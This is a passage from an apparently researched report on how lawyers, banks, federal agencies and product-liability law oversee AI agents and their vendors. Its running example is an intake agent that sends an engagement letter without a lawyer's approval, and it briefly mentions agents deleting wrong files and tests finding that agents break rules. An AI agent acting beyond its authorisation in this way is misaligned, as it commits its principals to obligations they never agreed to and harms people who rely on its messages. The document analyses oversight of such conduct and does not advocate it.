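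ABA Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, comes closest to letting the choice of a tool replace checking its work. It says that the right amount of checking depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer using AI to summarize a large set of contracts, for instance, need not read every contract if the lawyer has compared the tool's summaries with the contracts in a smaller sample and found them accurate. The opinion also says that a tool designed for legal practice, or for a discrete legal task, may need "less independent verification or review", particularly if the lawyer's earlier experience with it gives a reasonable basis for trusting the results.

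LawSnap (2026), a legal news tracker, reports that the Mississippi bar adopted the ABA text word for word as its Ethics Opinion No. 267, and that critics say the allowance contradicts research the ABA cites. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh et al., 2024) supports their concern. It found that AI research products LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters had built for lawyers gave false or unsupported answers between 17% and 33% of the time. The companies have since replaced those products, so the percentages are weak evidence about what lawyers can buy now. But the study showed that even products made for lawyers by companies they have trusted for decades can need checking.

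The ABA's contract example is easier to defend than its remark about legal software. A lawyer who samples an agent's summaries gets evidence of how it performs on the firm's own documents, which is small-scale conduct monitoring. "Designed for lawyers" describes only the product's market. The opinion combines the two in a single sentence, and a hurried reader could take the label as enough.

Even a good sample of an agent's work may not show how it will act. The law firm might test a hundred intake conversations and find every summary accurate without learning whether the agent will wait for approval before it sends a letter. National Law Review's *From Human-in-the-Loop to Human-at-the-Helm* (2026) similarly argues that once AI can act, lawyers must control what it is permitted to do as well as check what it writes. The ABA was concerned mainly with accuracy, but an accurate engagement letter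 can still go to someone the firm never agreed to represent.

### California: more autonomy, more oversight

In August 2025 the California Supreme Court directed the state bar to consider new guidance on AI, including "agentic AI" tools. The bar's trustees approved the resulting document, the State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in May 2026. Its main principle is that a lawyer's obligation to oversee a system increases with the system's autonomy.

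California avoids the question of whether software is a nonlawyer. A footnote states that "the duty of competence requires a lawyer to supervise technological agents". Competence is about the lawyer's own work, so the duty applies even when there is no other person to supervise. A lawyer also can't easily meet it by picking a good provider. California's Rule 5.3 still has the older title about "assistants", and the guidance on it is about people: managers should train and supervise staff who use AI tools.

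The State Bar of California's guidance covers AI agents and gives client intake as an example of their work. Lawyers remain responsible for reviewing and approving all "outputs, decisions, advice, and filings". They must not let an agent send client information outside the firm, including through automated communications, without appropriate safeguards and human review. They must understand when the agent can act without prompting and what data it can reach, and must reassess it periodically because updates and model changes can alter it. When choosing a product, lawyers should also find out how it uses and stores information, and a provider's general marketing assurances are not enough.

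The bar is also amending the official comments to its rules, though the drafts contain less about agents. The State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) would add a comment to Rule 5.3 requiring lawyers to instruct and supervise nonlawyer assistants in their use of technology, including AI, so the supervision again applies to the human who uses the software.

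Stephens (2026), in *California's proposed AI ethics rules have a blind spot for agentic AI*, criticises the drafts for never mentioning agentic AI after the court had asked about it. Stephens, who works for a company that sells services to lawyers, argues that Rules 5.1 and 5.3 were designed for supervising people and leave it unclear who supervises an agent that runs overnight. He also sees a problem with a draft comment to the competence rule, which would have lawyers verify any output they use in representing a client. If "output" means the final document, errors in the agent's earlier steps may go unnoticed. If it means every step, the lawyer must redo the work, so the agent saves no time.

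The dilemma is real for long research tasks but less serious for client intake. A lawyer doesn't need to retrace how the agent composed the letter to see that nobody has accepted the visitor's case. The letter won't show whether anyone checked for conflicts of interest, however, so the agent should present the result of that check alongside the draft. The bar has also softened the comment. In its summary of the June 2026 version, it asks for professional judgment about inputs and outputs, and reserves explicit verification for cited legal authorities. The text may change again, since the State Bar of California's *Public Comment* page lists the amendments as open for comment until January 12, 2027.

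California's legislature has gone further than the bar. *Senate Bill No. 574* (California Legislature, 2026), which the governor approved on September 30 and which takes effect on January 1, 2027, forbids lawyers to delegate the practice of law to generative AI. Lawyers must also take reasonable steps to verify the accuracy of AI output and make reasonable efforts to correct errors in the material they use (Carolino, 2026, *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys’ generative AI use*). They may not file a court paper containing citations that nobody has personally verified, whatever the source of the citations. The ABA allows lawyers to check less when they have chosen a tool well, but California does not, at least for these citations.

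The statute does not make clear what counts as delegating, a question Artificial Lawyer's *California SB 574* (2026) raised while the bill was pending. Lawyers at Holland & Knight, whom Carolino quotes, think it reasonable to let AI assist with research, drafting and correspondence as long as lawyers remain responsible for the legal judgment behind the work. On that reading, an agent that drafts the engagement letter is assisting, but the ban is more likely to apply if the agent decides to send it, because it has then arguably decided that the firm should take the case.

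### New York's guidelines and Florida's new draft

The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), approved on October 31, devotes Guideline 9D to "Supervision of Nonlawyers, Vendors, and Automated Systems" and Guideline 9E to "Agentic AI and Systems Authorized to Act". The title of 9D lists vendors and automated systems as separate things to supervise, a distinction that Oregon's opinion blurs, and the authority to act has its own guideline in 9E. The titles alone don't establish how much supervision a system needs or whether careful vetting reduces it.

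Florida is preparing a second opinion, this one on agents. *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines* (Robert, 2026) reports that under the draft, agents should never take depositions, negotiate claims or do other work that calls for a lawyer's own judgment. The draft gives the example of an agent that manages a lawyer's calendar by directing other agents to read emails, record meetings and notify the people attending. Each of those tasks has its own risks, and a lawyer who asked only for help with the calendar may not know they are happening. Clients should be told when they are communicating with an AI program and when an agent is recording them.

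As of December 5, 2026, the draft has no official force, even as advice. The Florida Bar's ethics review committee is due to vote on it the week of December 7. If the committee approves it, the board of governors would probably hold a final vote in the spring.

### Which texts bind, and what they ask of the firm

Few of these texts bind anyone. The ABA's Model Rules take effect only where a state adopts them, and the ABA's opinions are advisory. Florida Bar Opinion 24-1 carries a notice at the top that it is advisory. Oregon's opinion is advisory too, but under Oregon's Rule 8.6, a lawyer's good-faith effort to comply with such an opinion can count in the lawyer's favour in disciplinary proceedings. This is a weak safe harbour because it can reduce a sanction but does not prevent one.

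In California, *Request for Approval and Publication of Updated 2026 Practical Guidance* (Mohebbi and Brewer, 2026) describes the guidance as a resource for lawyers while the authorities consider further rules. The proposed amendments need the Supreme Court's approval and would change only the comments, which cannot by themselves be a basis for discipline in that state. New York's guidelines do not amend that state's rules either (Captain Compliance, *New York Bar Tells Lawyers*, 2026).

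The binding texts are the states' own conduct rules, California's new statute from January, and some court rules. *The New York State Unified Court System Has Adopted a New Rule* (2026) announced one of these court rules, which since June 1 has required lawyers who use AI for court papers to review those papers carefully. The rule does not cover a letter to a prospective client. An advisory opinion is not binding, but a disciplinary body may look to it when deciding what "reasonable efforts" meant.

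Applied to the law firm and its intake agent, the main texts ask for the following:

| Text | When choosing the product | For the engagement letter |
|---|---|---|
| ABA Opinion 512 (advisory) | Understand the tool's abilities and limits; vet the provider | Check to a degree that suits the tool and task, possibly less for legal software with a good record at the firm |
| Oregon opinion (advisory) | Vet the vendor and the products underneath; confirm that the firm can monitor and change responses | Lawyer approval before sending is prudent; a lawyer should review all messages promptly |
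| Florida opinion of 2024 (advisory) | Check the provider's reputation, security and confidentiality terms | Review as for a paralegal's work; tell the visitor that she is dealing with AI; give no legal advice about the agreement |
| California guidance (advisory) | Learn what the agent can do and reach; look past marketing | A lawyer reviews and approves; the firm reassesses the agent after updates |
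| California statute (binding from January 2027) | Avoid tools that would expose nonpublic information | Do not delegate the practice of law; take reasonable steps to verify the content and correct errors |

Suppose the firm had excellent references for its provider, a sound contract and a recent security report, but no lawyer looked at anything the agent sent. The firm would have met most of the expectations in the middle column and few of those in the right column. Its best defence is ABA Opinion 512, but even under that opinion it would need some experience with the agent that justified trusting it with letters.

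Under Model Rule 5.3, a supervising lawyer who learns of a nonlawyer's misconduct in time to limit the harm must take reasonable action. If the same standard applies to the agent, a lawyer who finds the letter in the logs the next morning should contact the visitor at once, explain whether the firm will represent her, and warn her about any deadline that could pass while she looks for another lawyer. A firm can't avoid this responsibility by leaving the logs unread, because the rule also requires reasonable efforts to supervise.

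None of these texts directly binds the provider, because it is not a lawyer. If its product lacks usable logs or an approval step, the firm can ask for them in the contract, add its own controls or buy a different product.

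## Vendor oversight in outsourcing and procurement law

Law firms have to work out much of their approach to AI providers themselves. Banks, by contrast, have had detailed instructions on overseeing suppliers for years, because they use outside companies to process payments, store data and answer customers' calls, and regulators worry about what happens if one fails.

Financial regulation starts from the principle that a firm can outsource a task but not its responsibility for it. In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted this principle in their joint *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships*. Under the guidance, a bank that uses a third party must meet its legal obligations to the same extent as if it did the work itself. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied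 to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. Under Article 28, a firm that buys technology services likewise remains fully responsible for complying with financial services law.

This principle determines who answers to the regulator, but not what the bank has to examine. Suppose a bank buys an AI agent that reads customers' complaints about disputed card payments, looks up the transactions, and grants or refuses refunds. If the agent wrongly refuses a refund, the bank is responsible, whoever built the agent. To prevent such errors, the bank could read the agent's decisions or the provider's audit reports. Outsourcing law covers the reports in much more detail.

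### From planning to exit

The US guidance (Federal Register, 2023) describes a continuous cycle of planning, due diligence, contract negotiation, ongoing monitoring and termination. Articles 28 to 30 of DORA cover largely the same stages. DORA is binding law, whereas the US guidance describes sound practice that banks can adapt to their own risks.

Before picking a provider, the bank works out why it wants the agent, what it will cost, how it could harm customers, and whether the bank has enough skilled staff to oversee it. For critical activities, this plan may go to the board of directors. DORA also requires firms to consider concentration risk, the risk of depending too heavily on one provider or on one that would be hard to replace. This risk is easy to miss with AI agents, because agents bought from two providers could both run on the same developer's model.

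Due diligence is the investigation of a particular provider. The US agencies' list of topics to investigate includes the provider's finances, experience, key staff, risk controls, security, incident reporting, subcontractors and insurance. They also suggest comparing the provider's marketing with what it can do. The investigation should fit the specific activity, so a long relationship is not enough. A bank that has bought accounting software from a company for ten years would still have to investigate that company's dispute agent.

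When a provider won't or can't share what the bank asks for, the agencies expect the bank to document the gap and consider how to reduce the risk. It could look for other evidence, choose another provider, or add controls and monitoring of its own. Monitoring an agent's conduct can therefore make up, at least partly, for weak vetting of its provider. For example, a bank that could not find out how a provider tests its agent might have staff approve every refusal for the first three months.

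The contract makes the bank's expectations of its provider enforceable. Article 30 of DORA requires every technology contract to describe the service, say where the provider will process data, and oblige the provider to help when an incident occurs. If the service supports a critical or important function, the contract must also set precise performance targets and require notice of developments that could materially affect the service. It must give the bank and its regulators the right to inspect and audit the provider.

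The bank then monitors the provider until the contract ends, and it should have planned for that ending before it signed. DORA requires exit strategies for critical or important functions, so that a firm can leave a provider without disrupting its business or harming its customers. The US agencies also ask banks to plan for moving the work to another company or bringing it back in-house. Bringing it back could be difficult for the bank in the example, since it may have reassigned the people who used to decide disputes.

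### What continuing review measures

Under the US guidance, a bank does its ongoing monitoring mostly by reading reports on the provider's performance and controls, meeting the provider's staff, and testing the bank's own safeguards. It looks for changes in the provider's finances, security, key personnel and subcontractors. Contracts usually add measurable targets, called service levels, such as keeping a system available 99.9% of the time or answering 95% of enquiries within a minute.

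A service level reduces thousands of acts to one number. If the agent decides 50,000 disputes a month and gets 99.8% of them right, it meets a demanding target and still mishandles 100. The bank can't tell from that number which customers were affected, or whether they had something in common, such as limited English. Somebody also has to check decisions to produce the number, and if the provider does the checking, the bank is relying on the provider's assessment of its own product.

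Outsourcing review covers individual acts in a few places. The US agencies want banks to track customer complaints, and a complaint usually concerns a single decision. But complaints reveal only the failures that customers notice and mind, and a customer who receives a refund by mistake is unlikely to report it. Incident reports also describe particular events. If the risk justifies it, a bank can test a provider's controls directly, for example by submitting invented disputes and comparing the agent's answers with the bank's policy.

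### Certificates and pooled audits

A large provider may have thousands of customers and can't let each of them send auditors. Under the *Guidelines on outsourcing arrangements* (2019) from the European Banking Authority (EBA), EU banks may instead join with other customers of the same provider in a pooled audit, or use certificates and audit reports that the provider supplies.

For critical or important functions, the EBA says a bank must assess whether certificates and reports supplied by its provider are sufficient, and should not rely solely on them over time. The bank must also check that they are current, that they cover the systems and key controls it depends on, and that their issuers are competent. It should keep a contractual right to request a wider scope and carry out its own audit. The EBA does not mention pooled audits in its limit on sole reliance, which makes sense because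 customers choose the auditors in a pooled audit and can decide what they examine.

A 2024 EU regulation supplementing DORA applies a similar limit to technology services. In July 2025 the EBA proposed replacing its 2019 guidelines with new ones that cover only non-technology services, leaving technology to DORA. A bank buying an AI agent would therefore mainly follow DORA.

The US agencies are more permissive, suggesting that banks consider certificates and independent reports on a provider's controls and check whether their scope is relevant to the work. Banks may also investigate providers jointly, but each bank has to judge the results against its own circumstances and remains responsible. Scope is a particular problem with AI agents because an auditor can confirm that a provider encrypts data and removes former employees' access without checking whether the dispute agent refunds the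 right customers.

### Data processors and stockbrokers

European data protection law contains one of the clearest duties of selection. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) calls an organisation that decides why and how to use personal data a "controller", and a company that handles the data on its behalf a "processor". Under Article 28, a controller may use only processors that provide "sufficient guarantees" that they will protect the data and comply with the regulation. If an Irish law firm put the intake agent on its website, the firm would normally be the controller of the personal data visitors entered, and the provider would be its processor.

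Even this duty continues after the firm has chosen a provider. The contract must limit the provider to processing data on the firm's documented instructions and must allow the firm to audit the provider. A certificate can serve as part of the evidence that the provider's guarantees are sufficient. The provider also needs the firm's authorisation to bring in another processor. If the firm has given a general authorisation, the provider must announce each change so that the firm can object.

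That last rule covers only some of the changes that matter for an AI agent. If the provider moved its product to a different developer's model and sent visitors' data to that developer, it would have to tell the firm first. The rule would not apply if the provider moved to a new version of the same developer's model, because no new company would handle the data. Yet the new version could start sending engagement letters without approval. Article 28 protects the visitor's data, and a provider could handle that data properly while its agent offered her legal services the firm had never agreed to provide.

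American securities firms must follow a supervision rule that focuses on conduct. Rule 3110 of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates brokerage firms under government supervision, requires each firm to have a system for supervising the activities of the people associated with it. A registered principal, a supervisor who has qualified for the role, must review the firm's securities transactions and record the review in writing. The firm must also review correspondence with the public and record the reviewer, the message, the date and any action it took to address a significant problem. FINRA specifies that merely opening a message does not count as reviewing it.

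A firm that hired a broker with an excellent record would still have to do all of this. FINRA lets firms review a sample of correspondence based on risk, but they can't rely on the broker's qualifications in place of reviewing his messages.

Rule 3110 concerns people, so it does not make an AI agent an "associated person". FINRA reminded firms in Regulatory Notice 24-09 (2024) that its rules apply to generative AI, whether a firm builds the tool or buys it. In its 2026 oversight report, FINRA suggested that firms using AI agents consider how to track the agents' actions and decisions, where to require human oversight, and how to restrict what the agents can do. These suggestions extend a conduct-based approach to software much more naturally than a vendor questionnaire would.

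### Bank models and the exclusion of agents

American banks follow separate guidance on "model risk", the risk of losses from relying on a faulty or misused quantitative model, such as one that predicts how many borrowers will default. A Federal Reserve letter known as SR 11-7 was the main text from 2011 until April 17, 2026, when the three banking regulators replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), also known as SR 26-2.

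The revised guidance treats suppliers differently from the guidance on third parties. Even if a vendor keeps its code, data or methods secret, the bank should have the product validated and keep monitoring its results. One method is outcomes analysis, which compares a model's outputs with what later happened. For example, a bank can check whether the borrowers that a purchased credit model rated as safe repaid their loans, without seeing how the model works. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell describes the new expectations for validating vendors' models as "streamlined" compared with SR 11-7, but they still cover the product's performance as well as the company that sells it.

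A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore does not cover the card-dispute agent, though it would probably cover a simpler statistical model that only estimated the chance of fraud. The regulators expect banks to use their own risk management to determine the controls for excluded tools. The guidance is also weak for the models it does cover, since a bank will not face supervisory criticism merely for departing from it. Regulators can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice.

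The exclusion leaves the general guidance on third parties in place, so a bank must still manage its relationship with an agent's provider. But it removes what would have been the most direct instruction to test and monitor the product itself. The regulators knew that more was needed, and they promised a request for information about banks' use of AI, including agents, in the OCC bulletin accompanying the change, *Model Risk Management* (2026). Such a request gathers views before regulators decide whether to act and imposes no new rules, according to The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. In September, Pape (2026) wrote in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that the banking agencies had spent the year putting agentic AI outside their guidance, while state attorneys general wanted Congress to move in the opposite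 direction.

The OCC partly filled the gap on November 4 with a framework for its examiners, announced in the bulletin *Super Intelligence* (2026). The title follows a recent executive order that replaced the government's term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence." The framework applies mainly to generative and agentic systems. Its main principle is that a bank's controls could become stricter as the consequences of an agent's failure or misuse increase. For example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts (OCC, 2026).

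This is close to a duty of supervision. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) describes how a bank might record which actions an agent may take, which data and systems it may reach, and when a person must review its work or suspend it. The bank might do this again after a material change. Monitoring could cover both average performance and rare events that would cause serious harm, which addresses the weakness of service levels. For the dispute agent, that could mean an alert whenever it refuses a claim above $5,000, regardless of its monthly accuracy.

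Vendor risk is one of sixteen components in the OCC's framework. The OCC groups it with testing, documentation and internal audit as a source of evidence that controls keep working, and covers permitted actions and human approval separately. The framework is written for examiners and sets no requirements for banks. As Morrison Foerster points out, it mainly shows banks what examiners may consider.

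### What the contract lets a deployer see

A bank can monitor its dispute agent only if it can get the agent's records, and when the agent runs on the provider's servers, that access often depends on the contract. Cleary Gottlieb's *Managing AI Risk* (2026), a memo for company boards, warns that customers have limited ability to monitor or constrain what an agent does inside a vendor's systems. A deployer with restricted access to logs and limited audit rights may be unable to reconstruct the agent's conduct or show a regulator that it complied with the law, even though it is accountable for that conduct.

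An audit right lets the bank, or someone it appoints, examine the provider's controls from time to time, while access to logs lets the bank follow the agent's work as it happens or soon afterwards. A bank could use its audit right to spend a week at the provider's offices every year and still be unable to find out promptly why the agent refused a particular customer. For that, it would need a contract that specified which actions the provider records, how long it keeps the records, and how quickly the bank can retrieve them.

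Notice of model changes matters for a similar reason. Cleary Gottlieb considers one-time due diligence insufficient because AI models keep changing. The firm adds that a vendor may put AI into a service the customer already uses, which may not trigger a new review or contract. The Consumer Bankers Association's *The Mythos Moment and What It Means for Banking* raises the same concern for the industry, including what happens when a critical AI provider changes its model or becomes hard to replace. A bank needs enough notice to rerun its tests before a change takes effect, and preferably the right to stay on the old version if the new one fails them.

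Warranties and liability caps determine who bears the loss when these precautions fail. A warranty is a promise about the product, for example that it will work as documented. A cap limits what the provider must pay, often to the fees the customer paid over the previous year. If the bank paid $200,000 a year for its agent and the agent wrongly refunded $3 million over a weekend, such a cap would leave the bank with at least $2.8 million of the loss. Cleary Gottlieb reports that vendors often limit or omit indemnities (promises to cover customers' legal liability) for AI-generated output. A provider with little to lose from its agent's mistakes has less reason to prevent them, so a low cap makes the bank's own monitoring more important.

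The US Federal Trade Commission's case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid shows how these problems can combine. Rite Aid bought facial recognition systems to identify suspected shoplifters. The commission alleged in 2023 that the systems produced thousands of false matches and that employees followed, searched or accused innocent customers as a result. One supplier's contract disclaimed any warranty of accuracy. According to the complaint, Rite Aid did not test the systems' accuracy before using them or properly monitor false matches afterwards. The company agreed to stop using facial recognition for surveillance for five years, and no court ruled on the allegations.

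A more careful choice of supplier could have helped, since the missing warranty was an obvious warning. But Rite Aid also controlled what its employees did after an alert and could have counted how many alerts were wrong. The commission faulted Rite Aid for failures both in choosing the supplier and in overseeing how the system was used.

### Two memoranda for federal agencies

In April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget issued two memoranda together on AI in federal agencies. M-25-21 covers how agencies use AI, and M-25-22 covers how they buy it.

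M-25-21 sets its strictest requirements for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. An agency must test such a system before using it, assess its likely effects, and monitor it for poor performance and harm. It must also train the people who operate the system, provide suitable human oversight, and offer a way to appeal. If the system doesn't meet these minimum practices, the agency must stop using it unless a senior official grants a waiver. These duties apply whether the agency built or bought the system.

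M-25-22 covers the supplier and the contract. Under the memo, agencies should avoid vendor lock-in, secure rights to their data, and stop vendors from using non-public government data to train publicly available AI without explicit consent. Contracts should let agencies test and monitor the product regularly and require vendors to give notice before adding new AI features.

If an agency used an AI agent to decide claims for disability benefits, M-25-22 would help it obtain test results and advance warning of changes. M-25-21 would require it to use that information to look for wrongly refused claims. Separating these duties makes it harder to mistake a good purchase for adequate supervision, and the purchasing rules make that supervision possible. Neither memorandum applies to national security systems, so neither covered the largest public dispute over an AI supplier.

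### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, as a supply-chain risk. The dispute began when Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions.

US procurement law uses "supply-chain risk" for the danger that someone could sabotage or manipulate a product to spy on, disrupt or degrade the systems that depend on it. Because the concept concerns what a supplier could do, an official can apply it without finding that a particular agent has done something wrong. Monitoring the agent would not necessarily remove the concern. Even if the military checked every action Claude had taken so far and found nothing wrong, Anthropic could still change the model later.

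Two courts reached different results on parallel designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, made under different statutes, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explained in "Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld" (November 2026). In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the other, two to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

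That reasoning would be hard to limit to Anthropic. Every model developer can influence its models, and any provider that updates its product remotely has some power over its customers' agents. A buyer can reduce the risk by controlling which version it runs or by arranging a replacement in advance. A buyer that excludes one supplier still has to supervise whatever it uses instead, since another company's agent could just as easily send an unauthorised message or delete the wrong file.

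Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. As of mid-November, the ruling upholding the designation stood.

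## Product liability for what an agent does

Regulators who apply outsourcing and procurement rules examine how the buyer chose a supplier, what it put in the contract and what it checked afterwards. In a product liability case, the court examines the product. If a hotel kettle with faulty wiring burns a guest, the guest can claim compensation from the manufacturer. The manufacturer owes the same amount whether the hotel researched the kettle's safety or just bought the cheapest one. The manufacturer usually can't avoid liability by showing that it was careful, either.

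Product liability would make an AI agent's provider pay for some failures, however well or badly the deployer chose that provider. The deployer's care would matter only if the injured person also sued the deployer, for example for negligent selection or supervision. But product liability applies only if the agent counts as a product, a defect caused the harm, and the law compensates that kind of harm. Each of these conditions raises difficulties for AI agents.

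### Software as a product in the EU

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. It covers products that first come onto the EU market or into use after December 8, 2026, while the old rules still apply to earlier products. The original text listed the date as December 9, which the EU corrected in May.

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) expressly includes software in its definition of a product. According to its recitals, which explain the articles but do not bind in the same way, software is a product whether it runs on the customer's computer or in the cloud, and a company that is the provider of an AI system under the EU AI Act counts as a manufacturer. Free and open-source software falls outside the directive if nobody develops or supplies it commercially.

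A deployer can also be a manufacturer. The definition covers anyone who develops a product for their own use, has someone else make it, or presents themselves as its maker by putting their name on it. A law firm that commissions an intake agent and launches it under the firm's name may therefore take on a manufacturer's liability, even if it thinks of itself as a customer.

The developer of the model inside the agent could be liable as the manufacturer of a defective component. It has a defence if the fault lay in the design of the whole product. For example, it might argue that the provider connected a sound model to an email account without an approval step. If both companies are liable, the injured person can claim the full amount from either.

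### When an agent is defective

Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that people have a right to expect. Courts apply the expectations of the general public and consider all the circumstances, including the instructions, foreseeable use and whether the product can learn after sale. Foreseeable use includes understandable lapses of concentration, so a provider can't assume that a lawyer who reviews two hundred drafts in a week will read the last as carefully as the first.

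Warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe, so a line in the manual admitting that the agent sometimes sends letters on its own initiative would not protect the provider. The recitals add that a manufacturer that builds a product that can start to behave in unexpected ways should still be liable for any harm that results. Read broadly, that sentence would cover almost anything harmful that an AI agent does. But the article it explains lists the ability to learn as only one circumstance among many, and courts have yet to decide how much weight to give it.

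A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product came onto the market. The manufacturer loses that defence if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within its control, and it keeps control for as long as it can supply updates. The provider that moved the law firm's agent to a new model version in June therefore couldn't defend itself by showing that the agent behaved well in March.

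Manufacturers still have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available while the product was under their control. A provider would struggle to argue that nobody knew agents sometimes break rules, since the AI Security Institute's tests found that they do. The defence might work better for an obscure failure that no known test would have revealed.

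The provider of a defective agent owes an injured person full compensation even if someone else contributed to the harm, such as a careless deployer or an attacker who exploited the security weakness that made the agent defective. A contract can't limit this liability either. A cap at one year's fees might stop a bank from recovering its own losses, but it would not bind a customer whom the agent had harmed.

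### Proving it

The injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. Most people who have only seen an agent's messages could not do this without help, so the directive lets the court order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence once a claim is plausible, with protection for trade secrets. If the defendant refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.

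The court also presumes a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned or broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. Under the recitals, such a breach includes lacking the logging functions the law requires. In a technically complex case, the claimant may need to show only that a defect was likely, and doesn't have to explain how the AI works. The defendant can contest all these presumptions.

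However, the directive's disclosure rules apply only to the parties to the lawsuit and leave evidence held by others to national law. If the law firm holds the logs and the visitor sues only the provider, the directive does not help her obtain them.

### Modifying the product

Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and supplies it or puts it into service becomes a manufacturer of the modified product. Where product safety law sets no threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original manufacturer did not foresee in its risk assessment, and also creates a new hazard or increases the risk.

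Ordinary configuration will rarely meet that test. A firm that chooses between "draft" and "send" is using a setting that the provider built and presumably considered. Writing custom code that lets the intake agent move clients' money would probably meet it, but the firm would have a defence if it could prove that the harm came from a part of the product its changes did not affect.

### The losses it leaves out

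The directive compensates individuals, not companies, and only for death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and loss of data. It does not cover property used exclusively for professional purposes, or data used even partly for those purposes. The recitals state that purely financial loss, invasions of privacy and discrimination do not by themselves create liability.

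This rules out compensation for much of the harm that office agents are likely to do. The visitor who misses a filing deadline because she thought she had a lawyer has no claim under the directive, since she has lost only money. A bank whose agent refunds $3 million by mistake and a job applicant whom biased software rejects have no claim either. Contracts may not help the customer. *Agents IA* (2026), from the French news site ActuIA, reports that JPMorgan makes clients bear losses from its AI agent.

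The recitals also exclude information, such as the content of an e-book. It is unclear whether a harmful statement in an agent's message is information or a sign of defective software. Law other than product liability can also cover such statements. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) describes a German ruling from June, in a case that was not about product liability, that made Google liable for its AI search summaries. The court treated the summaries as an expression of Google's own business and rejected the argument that users could check them.

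### National laws and a withdrawn proposal

People can rely on an EU directive against a private company only after national legislation implements it. Member states have until December 9 to pass that legislation for the Product Liability Directive. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from less than four months before the deadline, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve states had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress.

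Germany has since joined the first group. Its parliament passed an act on October 8 and published it on October 27, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026). As of December 4, Austria's government had consulted on a draft but had not sent a bill to parliament. In states that miss the deadline, injured people will mostly have to sue under the older national laws, though courts must interpret these in line with the directive as far as possible.

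The new laws will also differ somewhat. Finland is keeping its rule that manufacturers are liable even for undiscoverable defects, while Germany will still let makers of most products use undiscoverability as a defence. Reed Smith notes that the Finnish and Swedish proposals may make it easier for claimants to benefit from the presumptions in complex cases, which could conflict with the directive's aim of uniform rules.

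In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second directive, the AI Liability Directive, which would have helped with claims that depend on fault. The Commission withdrew it in 2025. The directive would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. It could have helped people prove that a deployer had been negligent in supervising a system, including in cases of financial loss where national law compensates it.

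Members of the European Parliament argued in October about bringing it back. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialists and Greens wanted AI companies to be liable like other manufacturers. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. But that Act does not give the visitor a claim for compensation, so it can't replace the withdrawn proposal. Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist, discussed the gaps left by the withdrawal with Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*

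### Three kinds of defect in American law

American product liability is mostly state law. Many courts follow another of the Restatements, the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* of 1998, which distinguishes three kinds of defect:

- A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's intended design, even if the maker took all possible care. One kettle in a thousand leaves the factory with a loose wire.
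- A design defect exists if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe.
- A warning defect exists if reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and leaving them out made the product not reasonably safe.

The category of manufacturing defects doesn't suit software well, because every copy of a version is normally identical. The bug that lets letters go out despite the approval setting is not what the provider intended, but it affects every customer, so a court might treat it as a design flaw. A missing approval step is more clearly a design problem, and the claimant can offer the same agent with that step as the alternative design. Courts in some states also consider whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect, which is closer to the European test.

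In prescription drug cases, American courts often let a manufacturer satisfy its duty to warn by adequately warning the doctor rather than the patient. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) suggests that similar reasoning could apply when a provider gives a professional adequate information about an AI system's sources, scope and uncertainty. On that view, a provider that had clearly told the law firm about unrequested letters might not owe the visitor a separate warning. She could still argue that the design was defective.

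### Product or service?

Strict product liability generally does not cover services. The provider of the intake agent could argue that it sells a continuing service because it runs the software on its own servers, charges a monthly fee and adapts the agent to each firm. The visitor could reply that the provider sells the same design to thousands of firms, and that people outside the contract cannot inspect that design, just as they cannot inspect a kettle's wiring.

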